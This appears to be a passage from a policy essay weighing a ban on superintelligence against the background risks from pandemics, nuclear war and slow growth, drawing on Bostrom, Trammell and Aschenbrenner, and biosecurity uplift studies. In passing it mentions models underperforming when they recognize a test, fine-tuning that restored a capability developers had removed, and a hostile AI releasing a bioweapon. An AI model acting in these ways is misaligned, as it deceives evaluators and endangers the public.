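Even modest concern for future generations can change the result. In the main example, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would fall from 32 to about 17 percent, and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 67 to about 81 percent. The loss of lifespan is so small because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date.

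### Relieving the hurry

If the case for an early launch depends on people dying of old age, slowing aging by other means would weaken that case. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) proposes slowing aging to reduce the danger from AI. He argues that despair about aging makes people more willing to gamble on superintelligence, and that visible progress against aging would make them less willing.

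Wood wants donors to fund an experiment that combines eight treatments in middle-aged mice and aims to at least double their remaining lifespan. In an earlier trial of four combined treatments, the benefits added up but fell short of that goal. Wood thinks a follow-up project is more likely to succeed, by the end of 2030. He has an interest in the conclusion because he is the executive director of the foundation running the experiments. He grants that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also drive the rush.

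Bostrom's formula supports part of Wood's argument. If a treatment doubled everyone's remaining life to 80 years, the best wait in the main example would grow from nine years to about 20. Bostrom notes that people could reasonably wait longer even before the treatment was available if they became confident that it was coming within a few years, since most of them would expect to live to see the launch. His results depend heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, but he does not estimate this.

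A treatment that works in mice may fail in humans, and even one that works in humans would take years to reach most of the world. It also wouldn't reduce the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Someone who expected to live for centuries would have even more to lose from these risks during a long moratorium.

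## Would a world without advanced AI stay dangerous?

People may find ways to reduce dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics without advanced AI, and the case against a permanent ban depends heavily on whether they can. If the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from such dangers stays at 0.1 percent, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent but falls by 1 percent each year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is only about 10 percent, because the yearly risks add up to 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. In that case, a permanent ban is safer than building any superintelligence that has more than about a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

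The table shows the chance of catastrophe for several paths that all start at 0.1 percent a year.

| Path of the yearly hazard | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% a year | 16% | 85% | over 99.9% | certain |
| Stays constant | 10% | 26% | 63% | certain |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 7% | 13% | 21% | certain |
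| Falls toward a floor of 0.01%, with the excess shrinking by 1% a year | 6% | 11% | 17% | certain |
| Falls by 1% a year | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

For humanity to be safe forever, the risk of catastrophe has to keep falling, and fall fast enough. Otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain, though it may take a very long time. If the risk in each successive period falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting level, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is still only about 60 percent after a million years. If people eliminated every danger except natural ones, which McAleese puts at 0.0001 percent a year, the cumulative chance would take about 100,000 years to reach 10 percent.

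The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low if humanity survives this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with a famous statement of it. Someone who supports a permanent ban and wants humanity to have a long future has to hope that the perils will end without superintelligence.

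### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom gave a reason to expect the danger to rise, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. According to the encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, white balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are technologies with mixed effects, and black balls are technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls mostly through luck.

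Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would act destructively.

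Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. He calls one "easy nukes", after a thought experiment in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current. A few people would destroy a city even if almost nobody wanted to. Another type is a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, so that governments attack out of fear. A third is a profitable activity that does a little harm each time but ruins the world when millions of people do it. A fourth is an experiment with a hidden danger, which could lead scientists to destroy civilization by accident.

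Biotechnology is the most worrying real case of the "easy nukes" type. Suppose each person able to make a pandemic pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of a release is 0.1 percent a year. If 100,000 people have it, the chance is almost 10 percent. The skills needed are becoming more common. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

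However, the hypothesis is about devastation, which can be much less severe than existential catastrophe. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's paper, reports that he defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from losses of that size. The hypothesis also gives no date, so the next black ball could be ten years away or a thousand.

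Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is not a straightforward argument against banning AI. Many supporters of a ban think superintelligence is itself a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. To protect against black balls, Bostrom proposes much stronger policing and global governance. Like the surveillance he suggested against nanotechnology, these might not require superintelligence.

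### Could humanity get stuck?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that technological stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous stage, with the means to destroy itself but without good defenses. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. *Why safety is not safe*, an online essay, adds that when one civilization faltered in the past, others carried on, but in a globalized world there may soon be no others.

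Other research could continue under a ban on AI, but progress might still stall as the population shrinks. In more than half of all countries, fertility is already too low to keep the population stable without immigration. In the model in Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), living standards rise because people discover new ideas, and a smaller population discovers fewer. The simplest version of the model assumes that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If knowledge grows by 2 percent a year at first and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future growth adds up to 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 on a logarithmic scale, so living standards level off at *e*², or about 7.4, times their starting level.

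The outcome is worse if ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of knowledge makes a given rate of growth eight times harder to achieve, living standards level off at about 1.9 times their starting level (the cube root of 7). Humanity would then never be much richer than it is today, and might continue to face a similar level of existential risk.

This is mainly an argument against bans that last a century or more. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and nobody can predict birth rates reliably beyond that. AI could do the work of the missing researchers, but narrow AI might be enough for some of it.

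### Can people become rich enough to be safe?

Economic growth may reduce existential risk by making people more willing to pay for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in a draft, then developed it with the economist Philip Trammell.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. The risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so moving through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the risk. If higher levels are eventually safe, faster progress lowers the total risk, even if the yearly risk rises along the way. If they never become safe, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

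If technology stagnates permanently, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe stays at its current level forever. In one thought experiment, the world keeps returning to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then than it is now, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again and again, and one of them would eventually end in disaster.

*Book Review*, a commentary on the argument, illustrates it with an example in which the yearly chance of nuclear war starts at 0.2 percent, and growth first raises it to 0.8 percent and then lowers it to 0.05 percent. If the dangerous period lasted 50 years, faster growth would have the lower total risk only after about 250 years. Anyone who cared mainly about the next century would prefer slower growth.

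To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share, *x*, of what it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and put all the new capacity into safety, both *x* and the hazard fall by half.

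Whether people would choose more safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1.5, a person who is four times richer gets half as much benefit from a 1 percent rise in consumption, but still loses everything in a catastrophe. A society may therefore accept new risks while it is poor and badly needs the goods, but it has more reason to pay for protection as it grows richer.

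The hazard can therefore rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. They cite several economic studies in support of a value above 1, but these studies measure how people trade ordinary goods rather than how governments respond to extinction risk.

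In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year in 2024 and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving everything after 2024 is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65 percent is not a forecast, because they chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see. But if growth did continue this way without superintelligence, a permanent ban would carry a total risk of about 35 percent, which is still safer than building a superintelligence with a 50 percent step risk.

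Slow growth can also make an eventual catastrophe certain in this model. With the same values, this would happen if technology advanced by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, because the hazard would fall too slowly.

### What the growth argument assumes

A richer society could choose a ban on AI as one of its safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include bans on risky production processes among the ways to lower *x*. They argue against slowing technology in general, but say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. Someone could accept their whole model and still support a ban if they thought AI was unusually dangerous and the rest of the economy could keep growing without it.

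The model also assumes that governments spend sensibly on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think real policy is far from this ideal. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman also objected that fear of rivals leads countries to take risks however rich they are. This is a serious problem for the argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads even though both were rich enough to care about survival.

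Even good policy fails if safety takes too many resources. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his original paper that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy greatly increases the danger and safety research quickly yields less. In the later model, if β were smaller than α, people could not lower the hazard even by putting all their new capacity into safety.

Faster growth helps only if safety speeds up with it, and can otherwise be harmful. Suppose treaties and institutions take a certain number of years to mature, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which these protections improve with time, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever at one rate of technological progress but none at a faster rate.

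### Does the risk come from time or from progress?

In the growth argument so far, the hazard has been a state risk. But progress also brings step risks, as when scientists try an experiment for the first time. If ten experiments each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10 percent whether scientists do them in one year or over a century.

Gan notes that slowing AI development likewise does not change the danger of each advance, though a complete pause, while it lasts, avoids that danger.

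Running experiments at the same time might also be more dangerous than running them one by one, because regulators have less time to learn from each. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for this with a number, ζ, that measures how yearly risk responds to the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time the same progress takes, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is less than 1, faster progress lowers the total. These results assume that safety policy doesn't change, but policy changes can make faster progress safer.

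When both waiting and progress carry risk, there may be a best speed. Suppose humanity needs 100 years at its present speed to reach a safe level of technology, and over that time waiting contributes about 10 percentage points of risk and progress another 10, for a total of about 20. Doubling the speed would halve the risk from waiting to 5 points but double the risk from progress to 20, for a total of 25. Halving the speed would do the reverse, and the total would again be 25. If progress stops, the risk from waiting grows for as long as the halt lasts.

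In a later version of the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, goes further and claims that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true only if the freeze is permanent and the hazard does not fall toward zero. People can reduce the hazard without inventing anything, by signing treaties, dismantling weapons and using existing vaccines more widely.

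Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if all the danger came from new inventions, permanently halting progress would be the safest choice. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* makes a similar point about state risk. If the hazard is low now but humanity must go through a very dangerous period before technology makes it safe, staying at the current level of technology may be better. Humanity could then survive for many thousands of years, even if not forever.

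### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the period of high existential risk will end soon. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a puzzle about people who think existential risk is very high. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent in every century, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected future from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a high risk does not make it more valuable to prevent a catastrophe now.

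The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to the expected future. People who believe both that risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value must therefore assume that the danger is temporary (the time of perils hypothesis) and that later risk will be extremely low.

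Thorstad finds the arguments for such a steep fall in risk too weak, at least those that don't appeal to AI. One argument is that humanity will grow wiser, but wisdom would have to increase quickly and then last. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying dangers, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology that could be deadly without anyone consuming much more. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post about possible extensions of the model, partly defends it on the grounds that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them. But a terrorist could use a published method without a large industry behind it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands Thorstad's criticism.

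Thorstad's conclusion could support either side of the debate about a ban. If the hazard is high and only superintelligence could end it, a permanent ban would leave humanity in danger until an existential catastrophe occurred. But Thorstad also thinks many estimates of existential risk are too high. A low hazard can last a long time without doing much harm. At 0.1 percent a century, the total risk over 10,000 years is about 10 percent.

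Space settlement might also end the perils, since a war or pandemic on Earth might not reach people living elsewhere. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's treatment of this possibility. He suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run unless it finds "a real game-changer", because preventing one catastrophe would still leave all the others possible. A ban on superintelligence might delay space settlement but would not forbid it.

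### What people have achieved without advanced AI

Humanity has already reduced several large dangers. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, an average fall of more than 4 percent a year. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Astronomers have found almost all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

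These examples strongly suggest that the hazard can fall without superintelligence, but they are not direct evidence that it will fall by 1 percent a year for centuries. Twelve thousand warheads may be nearly as dangerous as 70,000 if a war between their owners would still cause a nuclear winter. Tracking asteroids mostly showed that the large ones were not going to hit Earth soon, so it lowered estimates of the danger more than the danger itself. Treaties can also fail. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

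The largest non-AI entries in Ord's estimates are engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, and the record provides much less evidence about those. For the hazard to fall by 1 percent a year for 500 years, people would have to cut it about 150-fold while also containing any new dangers they invented. But they could gain most of the benefit without sustaining that decline forever, because about 86 percent of the total risk in the falling-hazard example comes in the first 200 years.

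### What happens to other technologies

A ban might leave other technology advancing as before, or it might slow that too. Suppose the existing hazard is 0.1 percent a year and, at the normal pace of progress, falls by 1 percent of its value each year. Suppose also that five dangerous inventions lie ahead, one every 20 years, and that each carries a 3 percent risk when it arrives. If the ban halves the pace of progress, the hazard falls by only 0.5 percent of its value each year and the inventions arrive every 40 years. If all progress stops, the hazard stays constant and the inventions never arrive.

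| Other technologies under the ban | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 300 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance as before | 19% | 22% | 22% |
| Advance at half speed | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| Stop completely | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Slower progress is safer over the first century because fewer dangerous inventions arrive, but normal progress is safer over a thousand years because better defenses have had time to reduce the existing hazard. The results would favor slower progress more if people used the extra time to prepare for each invention, and less if they could reduce the existing hazard without new technology.

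The effects of most proposed bans would fall between these cases, depending on how many of today's research tools they froze. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, warns that halting one technology does not keep everything else the same. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but power companies burned more of it as demand for electricity kept growing. If governments could no longer compete in AI, they might put more money into other weapons.

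Governments could also try to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. That would be difficult where the same experiment advances both kinds of work, but it would give a world without superintelligence a better chance of becoming safer than general growth or a general halt would.

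## Would advanced AI reduce the other risks or add to them?

Advanced AI could reduce other dangers or increase them, and could do both at different stages of its development. Critics who say a ban would leave humanity exposed are counting on better AI to protect it. But AI can also help attackers and make states more afraid of one another.

### Pandemics

Several defenses against pandemics don't require advanced AI. Health agencies look for new pathogens in patients and sewage, companies can develop a vaccine within a year, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2026 the US government imposed new rules on such orders, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

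Cleaner indoor air would also help. Filters remove airborne germs and ultraviolet lamps kill them, whether or not anyone has identified the disease, so both could protect people in the months before a vaccine was ready. The main obstacle is the cost of installing them in millions of buildings, which governments could pay under any AI ban.

AI could speed up much of this work. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* summarizes a US commission's recommendations that the government invest in AI to spot outbreaks, develop drugs and vaccines, screen DNA orders, and trace attacks to their source. Tracing could prevent some attacks, because a government has more reason to hold back if it expects to be identified.

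AI is already useful for design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used AI models during the Covid pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A later system, AlphaProteo, designed proteins that bound to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. But design is only a small part of the delay. Scientists designed one of the main Covid vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, then spent most of a year testing it and starting production.

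*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports a RAND team's conclusion that biology currently favors the attacker. Attackers, unlike defenders, do not have to run clinical trials or protect billions of people. Defenders have more money, equipment and open science, but this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI spreads. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that DNA screening could fall behind if novel organisms become easy to design, though it considers that well beyond today's AI.

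Successful biological attacks have been extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that few people want to commit one, and that those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will supply it.

### What novices can do with AI

AI now outscores specialists on written virology tests. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the same kind of test, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices may have used weaker models, but the gap between their scores and the models' suggests that they got only part of the benefit AI could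 provide.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on work, a randomized trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The others could use only the internet.

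Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on one task, growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which means AI may have cut the novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

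The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The researchers had expected about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also worked on simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, so even those who succeeded might have failed at a complete project on their own.

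It is also unclear whether the novices failed because they lacked practical skill or because the AI gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined one of the tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded, although people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

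Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a much larger effect on planning. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But someone who can write a feasible plan can't necessarily produce the virus, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support an experienced researcher can give.

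Developers' own results are mixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model outperformed at least three-quarters of human experts on one biological measure. Anthropic called this an early indicator of a more dangerous level of capability, but not enough to establish it. The paper describes the evidence on AI's help to attackers as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and notes that a model may underperform if it recognizes that it is being tested.

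The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, gave a novice more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The result was not statistically significant. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

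In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported in LiFO's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπορεί να αυξήσει το ξέσπασμα πανδημιών κατά 5 φορές*, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused pandemic at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of experts on a difficult virology test. Most did not expect this before 2030, but within months researchers announced that AI had done it. The actual risk may not have increased fivefold, since the laboratory trial suggests that good test scores do not translate directly into practical help. Most such pandemics also would not threaten humanity's survival.

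### Nuclear and great-power war

Deterrence is the main protection against nuclear war today. A country that attacks another nuclear power must expect retaliation, because it cannot be sure of destroying all its enemy's weapons first. Hotlines, satellites and inspections also reduce the chance that a misunderstanding leads to war.

AI could make arms control easier by checking far more satellite images and sensor readings than human analysts can. Governments might then sign treaties they now reject because they could not detect cheating. A superintelligence might also advise leaders, which Bostrom hopes would help them avoid war.

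Advanced AI could prevent some wars more easily than others. Governments sometimes fight because each overestimates its chance of winning, and a forecast that both trusted could correct the mistake. They also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, and better monitoring might help with that. However, each side would have to trust a system that its rival may have built or tampered with. Good advice also would not stop a leader who understood the damage a war would do and still wanted one.

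AI could also weaken deterrence. If it helped a country find its enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, that country might hope to win by striking first. The enemy, afraid of losing its weapons, might then fire early. Automation could leave people less time to catch errors. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false. An automated system that treated the warning as real could have started a nuclear war.

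War could also come from fear of what a rival is about to build. Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the United States and China each worry the other will turn AI into powerful weapons, which gives both a reason to speed up. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might prefer to attack while it still could, so the danger begins before anyone has superintelligence. A halt that both countries could verify would reduce this danger, but a halt by only one might leave that country more afraid.

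### Natural hazards

AI can do little to reduce the risk from natural hazards because that risk is already so low. Asteroid tracking and NASA's deflection test offer some protection, and AI might detect faint comets earlier or help plan a deflection. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, but food stocks and crops that need little sunlight would help people survive an eruption. AI could help develop those crops.

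Ord's estimates of the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics add up to about 0.02 percent a century. Even if superintelligence eliminated all three, a one-time risk of 1 percent from building it would equal the risk from about 5,000 years of exposure to them. Better technology could also add a little risk. Carl Sagan warned that people able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it.

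### Dangers not yet known

Some precautions work even when no one knows what the next danger will be. Governments can store food, build refuges and require scientists to review risky experiments in advance. Such reviews can work, since biologists recognized the danger from mirror bacteria before anyone had made them.

AI could look for similar hazards in many proposed technologies and design countermeasures before the technologies exist. But knowledge of a new hazard can also help people cause it. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to look for poisons. Within hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, some previously unknown.

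The same uncertainty applies to AI-designed viruses. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, so they might lead to treatments for bacterial disease. But they are also an early sign that AI may one day design viruses that infect people.

If AI compressed 50 years of research into five, dangerous inventions would also arrive closer together. AI could speed up some responses, such as designing a vaccine, much more than others, such as negotiating a treaty. Unforeseen dangers make up a large part of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk, so superintelligence might do the most good by protecting people from them, but nobody can say what those dangers would be.

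### Is AI likelier to save humanity than to destroy it?

Some opponents of a ban claim that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Whether this is true depends on what would happen without AI, because AI can save humanity only from a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-time 10 percent risk of destroying humanity, but would remove every other existential risk if it succeeded. On Ord's figures, the chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe over the next century is almost 9 percent. The chance that AI saves humanity from such a catastrophe is therefore about 0.9 × 0.09, or 8 percent. The chance that AI destroys humanity when nothing else would have is about 0.1 × 0.91, or 9 percent.

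Over two centuries at the same yearly hazard, AI becomes more likely to save humanity (about 15 percent) than to destroy it (about 8 percent). But if the step risk, meaning the one-time risk from developing advanced AI, is 50 percent, AI is about ten times as likely to destroy humanity as to save it over the first century. The claim that AI is more likely to save humanity is plausible only if the step risk is fairly low or the period is very long.

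Another objection is that less advanced AI may increase the danger before more advanced AI reduces it. Bostrom himself thinks that systems just short of human-level general ability could destabilize politics, help trigger a major war or spread the means to make biological weapons. If death rates change sharply around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because new medicines take years to test and distribute.

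Suppose the chance of a major war is normally 1 percent a year, but rises to 3 percent during ten years of rivalry over AI and then falls to 0.1 percent. It would take about 33 years from the start of the rivalry for AI to reduce the total chance of war over that period. That might benefit humanity in the long run but be bad for people who had to live through the first ten years.

### Stopping with the offense but without the defense

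A ban on further development would not remove the AI that already exists. Once a developer has published a model, people can keep copies of it, and no government can be sure of finding them all. Chan and colleagues cite a review that identified 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. The reviewers found that 61.5 percent of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

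It can also be hard to keep a published model harmless. The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it further and gave it a modest ability in that area.

So a halt could leave attackers with the help AI already gives them, while preventing defenders from getting the better AI they need. Bostrom includes this among the ways a pause could do harm. Its severity depends on when the halt begins. Suppose AI first multiplies Ord's estimated risk from engineered pandemics by five, and more advanced AI then cuts it to a fifth of its original level, while his other non-AI risks stay the same.

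| When the halt begins | Background hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe over the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI gives attackers much help | 0.09% | 9% |
| After AI helps attackers, but before it gives defenders enough help | 0.23% | 20% |
| After AI gives defenders enough help | 0.06% | 6% |

In this example, a government at the middle stage should continue to the last stage if doing so carries less than about a 15 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Otherwise, it should stop immediately and accept the greater risk of a pandemic.

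The fivefold increase comes from the forecasters' estimate for all human-caused pandemics, so the table would exaggerate the danger if AI mostly helped people cause smaller outbreaks. The danger might also be temporary, since people could install air filters, improve DNA screening and develop vaccines during the halt. If they steadily brought the pandemic risk back to its original level over 20 years, stopping at the middle stage would add only just over one percentage point to the century's risk.

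Defenders may also never catch up. Bengio points out that a hostile AI could choose the kind of attack that was hardest to stop. It could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies have a reason to avoid such weapons, because a disease can spread back to their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that reason. If attackers keep their advantage however advanced AI becomes, continuing development would only increase the danger.

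The effect of a halt depends on its rules as well as its date. A ban only on superintelligence would let companies keep improving other general-purpose models, which would help both attackers and defenders. A pause on the leading models, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, would stop both from getting better ones. Such a pause would be well timed if the models were about to become useful to attackers, but badly timed if they were about to become much more useful to defenders. The test results from 2025 and 2026 do not settle which is closer to the truth.

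### Would superintelligence end the other risks?

Much of the case against a long ban assumes that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursued the goals its developers intended, would end nearly all other existential risk. Binder's survival model depends on this assumption, and Bostrom made a similar claim in 2014. In 2026 he was a little more cautious, writing that superintelligence offers a chance to "eliminate or greatly mitigate" the threats humanity already faces.

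Advanced AI might reduce the other risks because a superintelligence could do science much faster than people, foresee dangers they would miss, and help governments cooperate. These abilities would be very useful against a new disease but less useful against a government determined to use its weapons. To prevent that, a superintelligence would have to persuade the government or have enough power to stop it.

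A single superintelligence more powerful than every government might be able to end war. But whoever controlled it could impose a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Even if its first controllers had good intentions, their successors might not.

If several countries had superintelligence, perhaps none could dominate the others, but their rivalry would continue. An American system and a Chinese system could each do exactly what its government wanted, including designing new weapons to use against the other country. Bengio therefore treats control of AI and coordination among the people who use it as separate problems, and expects immense benefits if humanity solves both. He also argues that well-behaved AIs might lose even if they outnumbered hostile ones, because a few hostile AIs might strike first with a weapon that the others could not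 counter.

Rival superintelligences might also make peace easier. They could show their governments how badly a war would end, find compromises that human negotiators missed, and monitor whether each side kept its promises. But this would help only if the governments wanted a settlement and believed what the systems told them.

The case against a permanent ban is weaker if some of the background risk remains after a successful launch. With a one-time risk of 20 percent from launching superintelligence and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ban becomes more dangerous than launching now after about 223 years if superintelligence eliminates the background risk. If rivalry leaves half of that risk in place, it takes about 446 years.

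## Is there a risk-free way to the benefits of AI?

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed several ways to get AI's help against pandemics and war without building superintelligence soon. All of them leave some risk, and they would take anywhere from a year or two to a century or more.

### Keeping to narrow AI

One proposal is to stop at AI that people can control. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, calls the limit of safe development a "Gate", beyond which AI systems outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants indefinite hard limits on the computation used to train any one model and on how fast the model runs. He thinks humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems inside the Gate. If some benefits require stronger systems, people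 could build those later, once they judged them safe enough. ControlAI's proposals would also leave narrow AI legal.

Aguirre's description of narrow AI suggests which benefits would survive. If people can specify a task precisely, for instance with a score, they can probably train a machine to do it, usually better than a person could. Designing a protein that sticks to a virus is such a task, because a laboratory can measure how tightly the protein binds. Other examples are spotting unusual germs in sewage, finding faint comets and screening DNA orders. Advising a president during a nuclear crisis is much harder to score, and so is recognizing a danger that nobody has thought of.

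Narrow AI would leave much of the existential risk from other sources in place. If it eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics but did nothing about the other dangers, the risk from everything except AI would fall from almost 9 percent a century to a little under 6 percent, on Ord's figures. Over a third of the original 9 percent comes from unforeseen dangers, against which narrow tools are probably least useful.

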